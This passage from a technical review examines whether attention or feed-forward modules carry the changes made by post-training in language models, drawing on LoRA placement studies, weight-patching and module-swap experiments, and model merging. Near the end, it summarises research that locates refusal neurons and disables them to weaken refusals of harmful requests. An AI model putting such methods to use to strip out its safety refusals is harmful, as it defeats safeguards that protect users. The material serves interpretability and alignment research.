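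Training only the feed-forward weights may work better than training only the attention weights because feed-forward weights make up most of the model, rather than because they have a special role in instruction following. This explanation doesn't depend on what the model is learning, so if it is right, we should see a similar result on almost any task.

One test on a different task fits that prediction. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) used adapters to store the contents of documents. Attention-only adapters were consistently the weakest, by 0.02 to 0.09 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. Without the document in the prompt, feed-forward-only adapters scored 0.207 on one dataset and 0.231 on another, compared with 0.208 and 0.221 for adapters on both modules. But we would expect the same result if models store knowledge in feed-forward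 layers, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Attention's part of the kernel must differ from the whole in pattern as well as size, so that a training step on one token carries over to a different set of tokens. If it had the same pattern and were only five times smaller, a learning rate five times higher would make up for the difference. Thinking Machines Lab searched for the best learning rate in each condition and still found a gap.

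Raising the rank wouldn't fix this. The adapter's contribution to the weights is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, $b_i$ is a column of $B$ and $a_i^\top$ is a row of $A$. This is an average of $r$ terms, and each has the same expected change in the first training step. A higher rank therefore adds capacity but barely changes early learning. Matching the number of trainable weights by doubling attention's rank corrects for storage space, but not for how attention learns.

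A better control would train a random mix of attention and feed-forward matrices with as many weights in total as the feed-forward modules. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* drew similar random sets from finished updates.

### A tie on an already tuned model

In *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found no overall difference between attention and feed-forward modules. They also found that gradients are spread very unevenly over the weights, so a module's size is only a rough guide to its influence.

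They estimated how much gradient an adapter on each matrix would receive at the start of training. Because $B$ starts at zero, the first step changes only $B$. If $G$ is the gradient for the original matrix, the expected squared gradient for $B$ is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{3\,r\,d_{\text{in}}}\,\|G\|_F^2,$$

averaged over the training examples. In Qwen3-8B, one down matrix in an early layer accounted for 15% to 18% of the total, out of 252 matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a down matrix in another early layer stood out. The same matrix stood out for instruction, maths and code data, and before any training had taken place, so its importance comes from pretraining and not from the new task.

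The researchers then trained rank-64 adapters on different parts of the Llama model. The table gives average scores on seven tests of general knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. The averages for the starting model and for adapters on both the attention and feed-forward modules come from the study's separate results on the same tests.

| Adapters on | All seven tests | Without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
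| Nothing (starting model) | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| Attention | 60.2 | 62.8 |
| Feed-forward | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| Both | 60.4 | 63.7 |
| One early down matrix | 63.0 | 64.0 |

Attention training and feed-forward training both score about 60, the same as the starting model. Meta had already post-trained that model, and the new training raised some scores and lowered others. The score fell most on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 50.4 to 44.2 with attention adapters and to 39.7 with feed-forward adapters. On the other six tests, feed-forward training scored 0.7 points higher than attention training.

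The tie is therefore weak evidence that the modules are equally good at learning. The feed-forward adapters had twice as many trainable weights as the attention adapters, and they seem to have learned more but also done more damage to existing abilities. Zhang, He and colleagues also used one learning rate for all placements, which may have suited some better than others. The single down matrix did best partly because it preserved existing abilities. It had only 1.2 million trainable weights, compared with 167.8 million for both modules.

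### Safety training with feed-forward adapters

Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested whether LoRA could avoid this effect in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on pairs of harmful requests and refusals.

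Full training made the models much safer but less accurate. Rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward modules made them about as safe and kept their accuracy close to the original. The updates from full training spread over many directions in each matrix, which may have disturbed reasoning without making the models safer.

To compare modules, the researchers trained the 14B model for ten epochs (passes through the data), tested it after each one, and looked at the best combinations of safety and accuracy. Adapters on the feed-forward weights alone gave about the same trade-off as adapters on both attention and feed-forward weights. The feed-forward adapters had fewer trainable weights, so extra capacity can't explain why they did as well.

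The study didn't include attention-only adapters. It shows that changing feed-forward weights is enough to teach refusal, but attention might also be enough.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then adapted one type of feed-forward matrix at a time. The up matrices alone often matched the full feed-forward module, and they did better on the two coding tests. The gate and down matrices did worse. The structure of a rank-1 adapter suggests a possible reason. On an up matrix, it changes the output by

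$$\Delta W_{\text{up}}\,x = b\,(a\cdot x),$$

so it can detect one direction $a$ in the residual stream, such as a signal of harm, and adjust thousands of neurons in response. On a down matrix, it reads the neurons' activations and can write only one fixed direction to the stream. Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave the cause open.

Adapter location also mattered. Training the up matrices in 16 middle layers, out of 48, worked nearly as well as training them in all layers, while training them in 16 early or late layers worked less well. Weng and colleagues found that most refusal writing occurred in the last quarter of layers when tuned models used their chat format. These results are compatible because a change in a middle layer alters the input to the later layers that write the refusal.

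This method didn't work in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and other abilities. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that reasoning is spread over more directions than instruction following and so tolerates small changes better. But this model was also much smaller than the others, which could matter.

### Full training for late attention layers

Zhang, Zhu and Lee (2026), in *Hybrid-LoRA*, seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion about which module needs training. They let each matrix have either full training or a LoRA adapter, with a limit of 10% on the share of weights that could have full training. To choose, they followed these steps:

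1. Add adapters to all seven matrices in every layer and train them briefly.
2. Estimate how strongly each adapter affects the loss on held-out data, while switching random halves of the adapters off.
3. Multiply the average effect by its standard deviation to get a score.
4. Start again from the original model, fully train the matrices with the lowest scores and give the rest adapters.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the method mostly selected attention matrices in the later layers for full training, while most feed-forward matrices kept their adapters. Zhang, Zhu and Lee conclude that a low-rank change is enough for most feed-forward modules but may be too limited for attention modules in the later layers.

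However, a low score means only that an attention adapter had little effect on the loss. This could be because the adapter was too restricted or because changing that matrix doesn't help much. The high scores of feed-forward adapters agree with Thinking Machines Lab's finding that these adapters produce most of the improvement. A matrix that gets full training therefore doesn't necessarily contribute more.

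The final results somewhat support the choice of matrices. The table shows average scores across six tests of maths, science, general knowledge and code after training with GSPO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO.

| Method | Trainable weights (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full training of the model | 1,544 | 51.0 |
| Hybrid-LoRA | 105 | 50.6 |
| Full training of all attention, adapters on feed-forward | 122 | 46.3 |

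Fully training all the attention matrices did much worse than training only the selected ones, so attention as a whole doesn't seem to benefit from full training. The study didn't run a matching test in which feed-forward modules were fully trained and attention used adapters, so it can't show which module benefits more from full training.

*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) offers more evidence that the choice of weights matters in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained only a small subset of the weights in LoRA adapters. With GRPO, training random subsets left the performance of Qwen base models unchanged, whatever the subsets' size. Training 10,000 to 50,000 weights chosen using gradients worked as well as or better than training the complete adapters. The choice mattered much less in supervised tuning.

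The chosen weights were concentrated in the value and output matrices of attention and the down matrices of the feed-forward layers. These matrices largely determine what attention heads and neurons write to the residual stream. Comparing all of attention with all of feed-forward could miss this pattern, because it groups the value and output matrices with the query and key matrices.

### Preference tuning

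None of the module comparisons so far uses preference data. Thinking Machines Lab tested supervised tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and the safety study used supervised training on refusals. DPO could behave differently because it usually starts from an instruction-tuned model and needs only small changes in answer probabilities.

Some recent work on preference tuning still uses attention-only adapters without testing feed-forward adapters, so it can't show whether those would have worked better. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) put rank-16 adapters on the four attention matrices in all its preference experiments. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) also froze the feed-forward weights during DPO, and varied the rank of the attention adapters and which layers had them.

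*LARA* (2026) comes closer to testing placement, but it compares layers instead of attention and feed-forward weights. It freezes both sets of weights and adds small trainable modules directly to the residual stream. Supervised tuning worked better with these modules at several depths, while preference tuning did as well with one module in a middle layer as with several. If preference tuning is generally less sensitive to placement, the gap between attention and feed-forward adapters could be smaller for DPO than for supervised tuning. Testing this would require repeating the Thinking Machines Lab comparison on preference pairs, with matched numbers of trainable weights and the learning rate tuned separately for each condition.

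### Adapters in attention, effects in feed-forward blocks

Even when training changes only attention, much of the effect can pass through feed-forward modules. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (Zuo, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment that put adapters on only the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers trained the model separately on four sets of instructions, covering English, Chinese, code and dialogue. They then disabled one attention or feed-forward block at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's top token changed.

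Feed-forward blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total change and attention blocks for 41.6%. The feed-forward share was between 57.3% and 59.5% on all four datasets.

That figure doesn't isolate the effect of training, because disabling a block also removes what the block already did in the base model. The feed-forward share was almost the same in the model without adapters, at 56.2% to 60.0% on the three datasets with a published comparison.

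A second experiment better isolates the effect of training. Zuo and colleagues ran the model with its adapters switched off and recorded the output of every block. They then switched the adapters on, replaced one block's output with the recorded version and let the rest of the model run normally. The resulting change in the prediction shows how much of the adapters' effect passes through that block. The table gives the feed-forward blocks' share of this effect for two adapter sizes.

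| Dataset | No adapters | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (English) | 58.1% | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| Code-Alpaca | 60.0% | 63.8% | 63.0% |
| Dolly | 56.2% | 62.5% | 62.2% |

The feed-forward shares are only 3 to 6 points higher with adapters than without them, so most of the feed-forward majority could come from the base model's existing division of work. The effects of the blocks also overlap, because a change in one block alters the input to every later block. The percentages therefore compare the effects of separate interventions and don't divide the training effect into independent parts.

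Only attention weights changed in this experiment, yet replacing the outputs of the feed-forward blocks affected the prediction more than replacing those of the attention blocks.

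## Replacing a base model's modules with tuned ones

Training one kind of module alone shows what that module can learn, but ordinary post-training changes all the modules at once, and each may then learn something different. To find out what a module learned in a released model, researchers can copy its tuned weights into the base model and see how much of the tuned behaviour appears. These swaps suggest that early feed-forward neurons contribute to instruction following and attention's output matrices to mathematical reasoning. The results are hard to compare, partly because a swap can fail to produce the tuned behaviour even when the module matters.

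### What copying weights can show

Activation patching copies a module's output from the tuned model, which also reflects changes in earlier modules. Weight patching copies only the module's weights, and the module still receives the base model's input, so any effect must come from the changes in those weights. In the "Answer in French" example, copying the neuron's output produced French, but copying its weights did nothing because tuning had not changed them.

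Sun and colleagues needed a measure of success for long answers, in which an instruction has to keep influencing each new word. They computed a task vector $v$ for each instruction by running the tuned model on prompts with and without it and averaging the difference in the residual stream at one position. Adding $v$ to the base model restored part of the missing behaviour, most strongly in middle to late layers. They chose the layer where this worked best as the anchor: layer 17 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 of 40 in Llama-2-13B.

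If $S(M,x)$ is the cosine similarity between model $M$'s residual stream at the anchor and the task vector, the weight-patching score of component $c$ is

$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{S(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c\leftarrow\text{tuned}},x) - S(M_{\text{base}},x)}{S(M_{\text{tuned}},x) - S(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right].$$

The score is the share of the similarity gap between the base and tuned models that closes when one component's tuned weights are swapped into the base model. If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.25 after the swap, the component scores 10%.

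The instructions came from IFEval, a collection of requests that a program can check. Sun and colleagues used six types: avoid commas, include a title, divide the answer into sections, put it in quotation marks, highlight parts of it, and write in capital letters. They left out the other types because their task vectors were too weak for the method, so the results cover only instructions that a single direction represents fairly well.

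### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

On the capital-letters task, copying activations had the largest effects for attention heads and nearby neurons in the middle layers, while copying weights had the largest effects for neurons in the early layers. All three Llama models showed this difference.

Sun and colleagues then disabled the highest-ranked components in the tuned model and, separately, copied those components' weights into the base model. The table shows the results for capital letters in Llama-3.2-3B.

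| Components | Disabled in the tuned model | Weights copied into the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads before the anchor, ranked by activations | Performance falls sharply | Little recovery |
| Neurons before the anchor, ranked by weights | Performance falls even more | Much larger recovery |
| Heads after the anchor | Some matter | Little recovery |
| Neurons after the anchor | Performance falls quickly | Large recovery |

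The tuned model therefore needs the middle-layer heads, but their tuned weights have little effect in a base model that lacks the signal they normally receive. Sun and colleagues propose that early neurons produce a signal from the instruction, middle-layer heads gather it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into words. This account fits the earlier finding that the critical heads attend more to the instruction after tuning. They also attend to it more than random heads in the tuned model do.

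The same division of roles appeared across the six tasks, but mostly different components filled those roles. When the researchers copied the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction into the base model, its performance on that instruction usually improved more than its performance on the other five.

Ranking neurons by only their gate weights or only their up weights, which control activation, reproduced much of the ranking based on all their weights. Ranking by down weights reproduced much less of it. Neurons chosen by their gate and up weights together restored the most behaviour, so the learned change seems to lie more in when these neurons activate than in what they output.

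As a further check, for each of the 20 most important heads, the researchers identified the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes best supported it. On average, weight patching had also identified 34% to 37% of these neurons. That is far above chance, but some overlap would be expected regardless of what the heads do, because both rankings multiply weight changes by gradients of the same similarity to the task vector.

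### Unequal units and approximate scores

The comparison of heads with neurons favours neurons because Sun and colleagues' unit for a neuron includes all its weights, while their unit for a head includes only the query and output weights. In Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, several heads share each set of key and value weights, so copying those would change more than one head. The omitted key and value weights make up 20% of the attention weights in Llama-3.1-8B, 25% in Llama-3.2-3B, and half in Llama-2-13B, where every head has its own. If tuning changed these weights, and so changed which earlier words a head attends to or what information it takes from them, the head scores would not reflect it.

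The restoration tests also copied different numbers of weights for heads and neurons, because they matched the two by percentage, from 1% to 5%. In Llama-3.2-3B, 5% of the neurons hold about 106 million weights, while the query and output weights of 5% of the heads total about 26 million. Some of the neurons' advantage could come from copying about four times as many tuned weights.

A fairer comparison uses equal numbers of the same kind of component. Sun and colleagues copied the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models, selecting them once by the activation ranking and once by the weight ranking. The components with high weight-patching scores consistently restored more instruction following. This is good evidence that the scores identify useful weight changes, but it can't show whether heads or neurons carry more of the change.

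Most neuron scores are approximations. Testing every neuron in the 13B model takes about 20 days on the study's three graphics cards, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients in 28 seconds:

$$\text{change in } S \approx \sum_{p\in c} \Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial S(M_{\text{base}},x)}{\partial\theta_p},$$

where $\Delta\theta_p$ is the change that tuning made to weight $p$. In the 3B model, 80% of the top 1,000 neurons were the same under the exact and approximate methods. The overlap was only 53% in the 8B model and 49% in the 13B model. The broad pattern across layers may survive such errors, but a list of particular neurons in the larger models is much less reliable.

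Sun and colleagues also found that feed-forward matrices, particularly the gate matrices, changed more relative to their original size than attention matrices did. They present this as consistent with the patching results, not as a causal test. For models from other families (Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B), they tested only one instruction, capital letters, and ranked components across the whole network instead of separating those before and after the anchor. These tests can compare heads with neurons but can't confirm the sequence from early neurons to middle heads to later neurons.

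The scores did help with merging models. Sun and colleagues combined a coding model and an instruction-following model, both trained from Llama-2-13B, and gave each model more influence over the components where its score was higher. The merged model scored 54.0 on IFEval, against 40.3 for a plain average of the weights and 35.5 for the instruction model alone. The plain average also beat the instruction model, so merging must do more than preserve the weights that carry instruction following.

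### The output projection in reasoning models

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, instead propose that attention's output matrix is the most important module for reasoning, and perhaps the only essential one. They compared DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion weights, with the Qwen and Llama models from which DeepSeek trained them.

Their first evidence is the size of the weight updates. The output matrix had the second-largest update of any matrix type in the 1.5B model and the largest in all the bigger ones. In the 14B and 32B models, its update was at least twice the size of any other, although each feed-forward matrix has more weights. The distribution of relative changes also had two peaks for the output matrix and one peak, centred on zero, for every other type. He and Cao found that the output matrix's singular values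 grew, but they studied several of the same DeepSeek models, so the two studies aren't independent evidence.

In their second test, Shao and Wu copied one group of matrices at a time, in every layer, from the 1.5B reasoning model into its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, without further training. They then ran each resulting model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Matrices copied | Problems solved | Average answer length (tokens) |
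|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2 | 2,421 |
| Output | 6 | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value | 0 | 2,058 |
| Feed-forward | 0 | 15,532 |
| All (reasoning model) | 7 | 11,892 |

It is surprising that a model assembled this way works at all, and replacing the output matrices alone brought it close to the full reasoning model. But the merged model solved only four more problems than the base model. Even if it solved both of the problems the base model solved and four new ones, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125.

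The longer answers may simply result from the copied matrices being larger, which increases everything attention adds to the residual stream. Shao and Wu did not test this. Multiplying the base model's own output matrices by about 1.36, the growth that He and Cao measured in the 1.5B model, would show whether this increase alone is enough to make the model reason for longer.

In models with 7 billion or more weights, copying the output matrices still lengthened answers and did not reduce accuracy, but it did not notably improve results on hard problems. Shao and Wu suspected that the normalisation layers were the cause, because these differ more between the base and reasoning versions of the larger models. Copying those layers as well did not help. They then suggested that the copied normalisation weights were incompatible with the rest of the base model.

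### Freezing everything except attention's output

For the larger sizes, Shao and Wu instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions, freezing different parts in different runs. Training failed to converge unless they also trained the input embeddings and the matrix that scores the vocabulary, so they trained these "vocabulary weights" in every run, along with the normalisation layers. The table gives the number of AIME problems solved, out of 30, and percentages for MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science.

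| Weights trained | AIME, 32B | MATH, 32B | GPQA, 32B | AIME, 14B | MATH, 14B | GPQA, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 83.6 | 48.5 | 4 | 81.0 | 44.9 |
| Vocabulary only | 6 | 75.6 | 44.4 | 4 | 72.2 | 41.4 |
| Vocabulary and output | 11 | 89.0 | 52.0 | 8 | 84.8 | 48.5 |
| Vocabulary and all attention | 9 | 88.6 | 52.5 | 7 | 85.4 | 49.0 |
| Everything | 11 | 90.6 | 59.1 | 8 | 87.2 | 53.0 |

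On AIME, training only the output matrices did as well as training everything. The other tests, which have more questions, show a gap, and it is largest on GPQA. Training the output matrices raised the 32B model's GPQA score by 3.5 points, compared with 10.6 for full training, and the 14B model's by 3.6 points, compared with 8.1.

The experiment shows that output matrices can learn much of this kind of reasoning when the vocabulary weights change with them. It doesn't show that they learn it better than feed-forward modules do, because Shao and Wu didn't test freezing attention and training the feed-forward weights. When Thinking Machines Lab made that comparison with LoRA, feed-forward weights did better on MATH.

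Shao and Wu also argue that full training overfits, because its training loss fell in a way that suggests memorisation. Full training still matched or beat every other version on all three tests, so the scores don't support this as an objection to it.

### Disabling modules

In their last experiment, Shao and Wu tested which modules a model needs for ordinary conversation. They took layers 5 to 30 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B and either set one type of matrix to zero, replaced it with random numbers, or removed the layers. They then judged whether the model still produced sensible sentences that fitted the conversation.

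| Matrix | Set to zero | Replaced with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Nonsense | Nonsense |
| Key | Nonsense | Nonsense |
| Value | Sensible answer | Fluent but off topic |
| Output | Sensible answer | Sensible answer |
| Gate, up or down | Nonsense | Nonsense |

They conclude that the output matrix is mainly for reasoning and that the other matrices, especially queries, keys and the feed-forward ones, support conversation.

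The formulas for the modules suggest a different reading, because setting the output matrix to zero removes everything attention adds in these layers, including any effect of the query and key matrices. The model could still hold a conversation after this change, so it doesn't need the query and key matrices in these layers to do so. Setting queries or keys to zero does more damage to this model than removing attention's output, because every attention score becomes zero and each head then adds a misleading, equally weighted average of information from all earlier positions to the residual stream.

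Setting the gate, up or down matrix to zero is also the same test, because each makes the feed-forward module's output zero. The experiment shows that the model could converse without attention's contribution in 26 layers but not without the feed-forward contribution. The table describes one conversation, although Shao and Wu saw similar patterns in others. The test also examines one finished model, so it doesn't show which of these functions came from post-training.

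### Why a swap can fail

The effect of a copied module depends on the modules around it. In a variant of the French example, suppose that a head in the base model writes a signal of 0.4 in direction A, and a neuron responds to A. After tuning, the same head writes a signal of 3 in direction B, and the same neuron responds to B. As before, the model answers in French if the push exceeds 2.

| Head's weights | Neuron's weights | Push | Answer |
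|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.4 | English |
| Tuned | Base | 0 | English |
| Base | Tuned | 0 | English |
| Tuned | Tuned | 3.0 | French |

If we use the push instead of similarity to the task vector, either component alone gets a weight-patching score of $(0-0.4)/(3.0-0.4)$, or −15%. Each therefore seems slightly harmful, but the tuned model needs both to answer in French.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured this dependence by combining early and late layers from different models. The late part covers roughly the last 40% of the network, including both attention and feed-forward modules. At the first word on which a base model and its tuned version disagree, let $Y(U,L)$ be the preference for the tuned model's word when the early layers come from model $U$ and the late layers from model $L$. The preference is the difference between the two words' scores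 before softmax. The effect of installing the tuned late layers is

$$\Delta_B = Y(B,T) - Y(B,B), \qquad \Delta_T = Y(T,T) - Y(T,B),$$

where $B$ is the base model and $T$ the tuned one. If the late layers work equally well with either model's early layers, $\Delta_T - \Delta_B$ is zero.

Across five base-instruct pairs from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, $\Delta_B$ averaged 0.76 and $\Delta_T$ averaged 2.44, so the tuned late layers had less than a third of their normal effect when they followed the base model's early layers. They made the tuned model's word the top prediction in 22% of cases after base early layers and in 51% after tuned ones. Zhou chose points where the models disagree, which exaggerates how much the late layers depend on the early ones on average. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the difference between $\Delta_T$ and $\Delta_B$ was 56% as large.

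Some late changes transfer without this loss. OpenMath2, a maths model trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had a $\Delta_B$ of 3.43 on maths prompts and a $\Delta_T$ of 3.28. Its late layers worked just as well with the base model's early layers as with its own, so a large learned effect does not have to depend on other learned changes.

To find what causes the dependence, Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One model in each pair received the request in ordinary language, and the other received an invented code such as "DAX". The code increased $\Delta_T - \Delta_B$ by 5.6 in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the difference rose in all six training runs. A base model can already interpret a request for JSON, but its early layers have to learn what "DAX" means before the late layers can use it. Two weight changes that produce the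 same answers can therefore have very different effects in a swap.

A component in the first layer receives nearly the same input in both models, so its tuned weights can work normally after a transfer. A late component receives a base-model input that may lack the signal it learned to use. One-at-a-time weight patching therefore tends to favour early components, which could explain some of the early neurons' advantage over middle-layer heads. This bias can't explain all the weight-patching results, since neurons after the anchor also restored a large part of the behaviour.

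Shao and Wu's zero scores don't show whether the copied feed-forward weights contain useful reasoning skills. After the swap, the 1.5B model repeated phrases such as "walking speeds faster" so often that its answers averaged more than 15,000 tokens. A model in that state can't solve any problems, whatever skills its weights contain. Feed-forward updates do transfer alone in other pairs of models, such as the medical models in *Beyond Endpoint Gains*.

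The effect of a swap can also vary with depth. In their layer-wise study of supervised tuning, Zhao and colleagues exchanged blocks of whole layers between base and tuned models. Exchanging early or late blocks worsened performance, but exchanging middle blocks sometimes improved it slightly. They suggest that middle layers are less tightly coupled to the rest of the network.

A swap can have a large effect without recreating the tuned model's mechanism. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the base version of the Apertus model scored 0.43 on the study's measure and the supervised-tuned version scored −0.04. When researchers put some of the tuned model's internal states into the base model at layer 12, the score fell to −0.48, a drop almost twice the difference between the two models, so the hybrid had an effect that neither original model has.

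Testing an ability that the swap should not affect helps show whether the swap has damaged the model generally. When Gupta and colleagues exchanged attention patterns, for example, answers to questions without a misleading cue stayed correct, so general damage can't explain their results.

### Mixing two tuned models

Another way to reduce the risk of mismatch is to move gradually from one set of weights to another. So, Wu and Lin (2026), in *GRIP*, did this with two tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. They set each module's weights to

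$$W = \alpha W_{\text{reasoning}} + (1-\alpha)W_{\text{direct}}.$$

The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for either the attention modules or the feed-forward modules, and kept everything else at an even mix. They tested each mixture on maths, science and coding problems.

| Modules varied | Range of average accuracy | Increase in answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.690–0.722 | 26% |
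| Feed-forward | 0.612–0.782 | 178% |

Feed-forward weights clearly affect both accuracy and length more than attention weights do. The range for attention is so narrow that much of it could be noise. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by 0.007. The best mixture used 90% reasoning weights in the feed-forward modules and reached 0.782, compared with 0.760 for the best mixture that used the same $\alpha$ throughout.

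Qwen3-4B has about three times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so we would expect feed-forward modules to have some advantage from size alone. The accuracy range is about five times as wide for feed-forward modules, which is more than the difference in size, but accuracy need not rise in proportion to the number of weights. The two models that So and colleagues compared had both been through post-training, so the result describes the difference between a reasoning model and a direct one and would not show attention changes that both models share.

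Attention's flat curve may also hide opposing effects in different layers. Next, So and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose a separate $\alpha$ for every attention and feed-forward module, rewarding short, correct answers. All the values started at 0.8, and the attention values spread out across layers about as much as the feed-forward values. Early attention modules had values of 0.85 to 0.9, while late ones settled around 0.6. This suggests that attention matters, since its values might otherwise have stayed near 0.8.

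The final mixture scored 76.5%, slightly above the reasoning model's 76.0%, and used 27% fewer tokens. A version with one shared value per layer scored 73.5%. The three-point gap is evidence, according to So and colleagues, that attention and feed-forward modules need separate values. But they tested the shared version after 230 training steps and the separate version after 750, so some of the gap could come from the extra training.

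### Feed-forward grafts and late decisions

In *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026), a companion to the four-way test, Zhou swapped feed-forward modules between base and instruct models to see when in the network a model settles on its next word. If $p_\ell$ is the prediction that the residual stream would give after layer $\ell$, and $p_L$ is the final prediction, the distance at that layer is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\ell \,\|\, p_L).$$

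In all six model pairs, the instruct model approached its final prediction later in the network than the base model did. The difference remained when Zhou compared only words on which the two models ended up similarly confident, so the instruct models' greater confidence doesn't fully explain it.

Zhou then swapped the feed-forward modules in a block of layers spanning about 40% of the network, keeping the preceding text fixed. Zhou measured the effect as the change in average distance over the last 20% of layers, in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information. The table gives the results for late blocks.

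| Model family | Tuned modules in the base model | Base modules in the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.61 | −0.82 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.49 | −1.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.31 | −0.29 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.18 | −0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.12 | −0.27 |
| **Average** | **+0.34** | **−0.51** |

Putting the tuned model's late feed-forward modules into the base model delayed the base model's decision, and the reverse swap brought the tuned model's decision forward. Tuned modules in early or middle blocks had almost no effect on the base model (−0.03 and −0.05). In a separate control, random changes of matching size in the late layers moved the distance by only 0.003, so the effect of the late swaps is not just a response to any disturbance there.

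The late blocks have a built-in advantage because they contain the layers where Zhou measured the distance. In a follow-up on the same five families, the effect of tuned modules on the base model also fell from 0.34 to 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. The effect of the reverse swap, which puts base modules into the tuned model, was more stable at −0.63, but base modules from a slightly earlier block also had an effect of −0.38. Zhou therefore does not claim that the change belongs only to the late layers. The experiment also can't show whether feed-forward modules influence the delay more than attention does, because it didn't include matching swaps of attention modules.

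Zhou linked Gemma's late feed-forward modules to its behaviour by having the tuned model write full answers with and without the base model's versions of those modules. In blind comparisons on conversational prompts, judges preferred the unmodified model's answers 94.7% of the time. The average rating for assistant-like style fell from 4.73 to 3.93 after the late swap but was 4.75 after an early one. On small sets of 60 general-knowledge questions and 40 reasoning problems, accuracy fell only from 51.7% to 48.3% on the former and rose from 85.0% to 92.5% on the latter. Since the modified model could still answer questions, general incompatibility between the parts probably doesn't explain why it lost some of its assistant style.

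## Consistency across model families and architectures

Zhou's swaps of late feed-forward modules had effects in the same direction in all five model families, but the effect on the base model was five times larger in Gemma than in Mistral. Some broad findings also hold in several families, such as that post-training changes both kinds of module and mostly reuses the base model's attention heads. Details such as how many neurons control refusal or where adapters work best differ between models, and it is often unclear whether the architecture or the training recipe causes the difference.

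### How perturbation probing scores neurons

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for the feed-forward neurons behind refusal and other behaviours in 13 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and SmolLM families. They treat refusal as a choice about the first token of the answer and measure it with the refusal gap, which is the average score of a few refusal tokens, such as "Sorry", minus the average score of a few compliance tokens, such as "Sure". A positive gap predicts a refusal, and the prediction matched what the model wrote for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts in three families.

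The method scores each neuron in three steps:

1. Run the model on a harmful request and record the neuron's activation $a_j$.
2. Swap neighbouring letters in the request's key words and record the new activation $\tilde a_j$. People can still read the words, but the model splits them into different tokens and recognises them less well.
3. Multiply the change in activation by the neuron's direct pull on the refusal gap.

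If $v$ is the average output embedding of the refusal tokens minus that of the compliance tokens, and $d_j$ is the vector the neuron writes, the score is

$$I_j = (v\cdot d_j)(\tilde a_j - a_j).$$

A neuron's score is its pull multiplied by the change in its activation. If a neuron has a pull of 0.5 and its activation falls from 3 to 1, its score is −1. If a second neuron's activation falls five times as much, from 3 to −7, but its pull is only 0.01, its score is −0.1. Liu and colleagues combined the scores over 16 prompts and kept the 50 neurons with the largest scores, positive or negative. They then disabled those neurons to check that they mattered.

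The score measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so it favours neurons near the end of the network. In Qwen3-4B, the 50 chosen neurons, out of 350,208, were in roughly the last fifth of the layers. Disabling all 50 reduced the refusal gap by 64%, while disabling random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 new prompts, disabling the chosen neurons reduced the gap by 57%.

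Disabling the neurons changed how the model refused more than whether it refused. In a test with 520 harmful requests, the model usually replaced a stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or dangerous, and Liu and colleagues classed only three answers as compliance. In a smaller test on the original prompts, however, they judged that 12 of 14 refusals became compliance, so the result seems to depend on how strictly one defines compliance.

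### Refusal in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

To compare models, Liu and colleagues calculated how much refusal signal the last feed-forward module adds relative to the signal already in the residual stream:

$$\text{FFN/Skip} = \frac{|v\cdot m|}{|v\cdot h|}.$$

Here $h$ is the stream entering the last layer, and $m$ is that layer's feed-forward update. "Skip" means the skip connections that carry the stream past each module. If the stream has a refusal signal of 10 and the last module adds 5.7, the ratio is 0.57, which is the ratio in Qwen3-4B.

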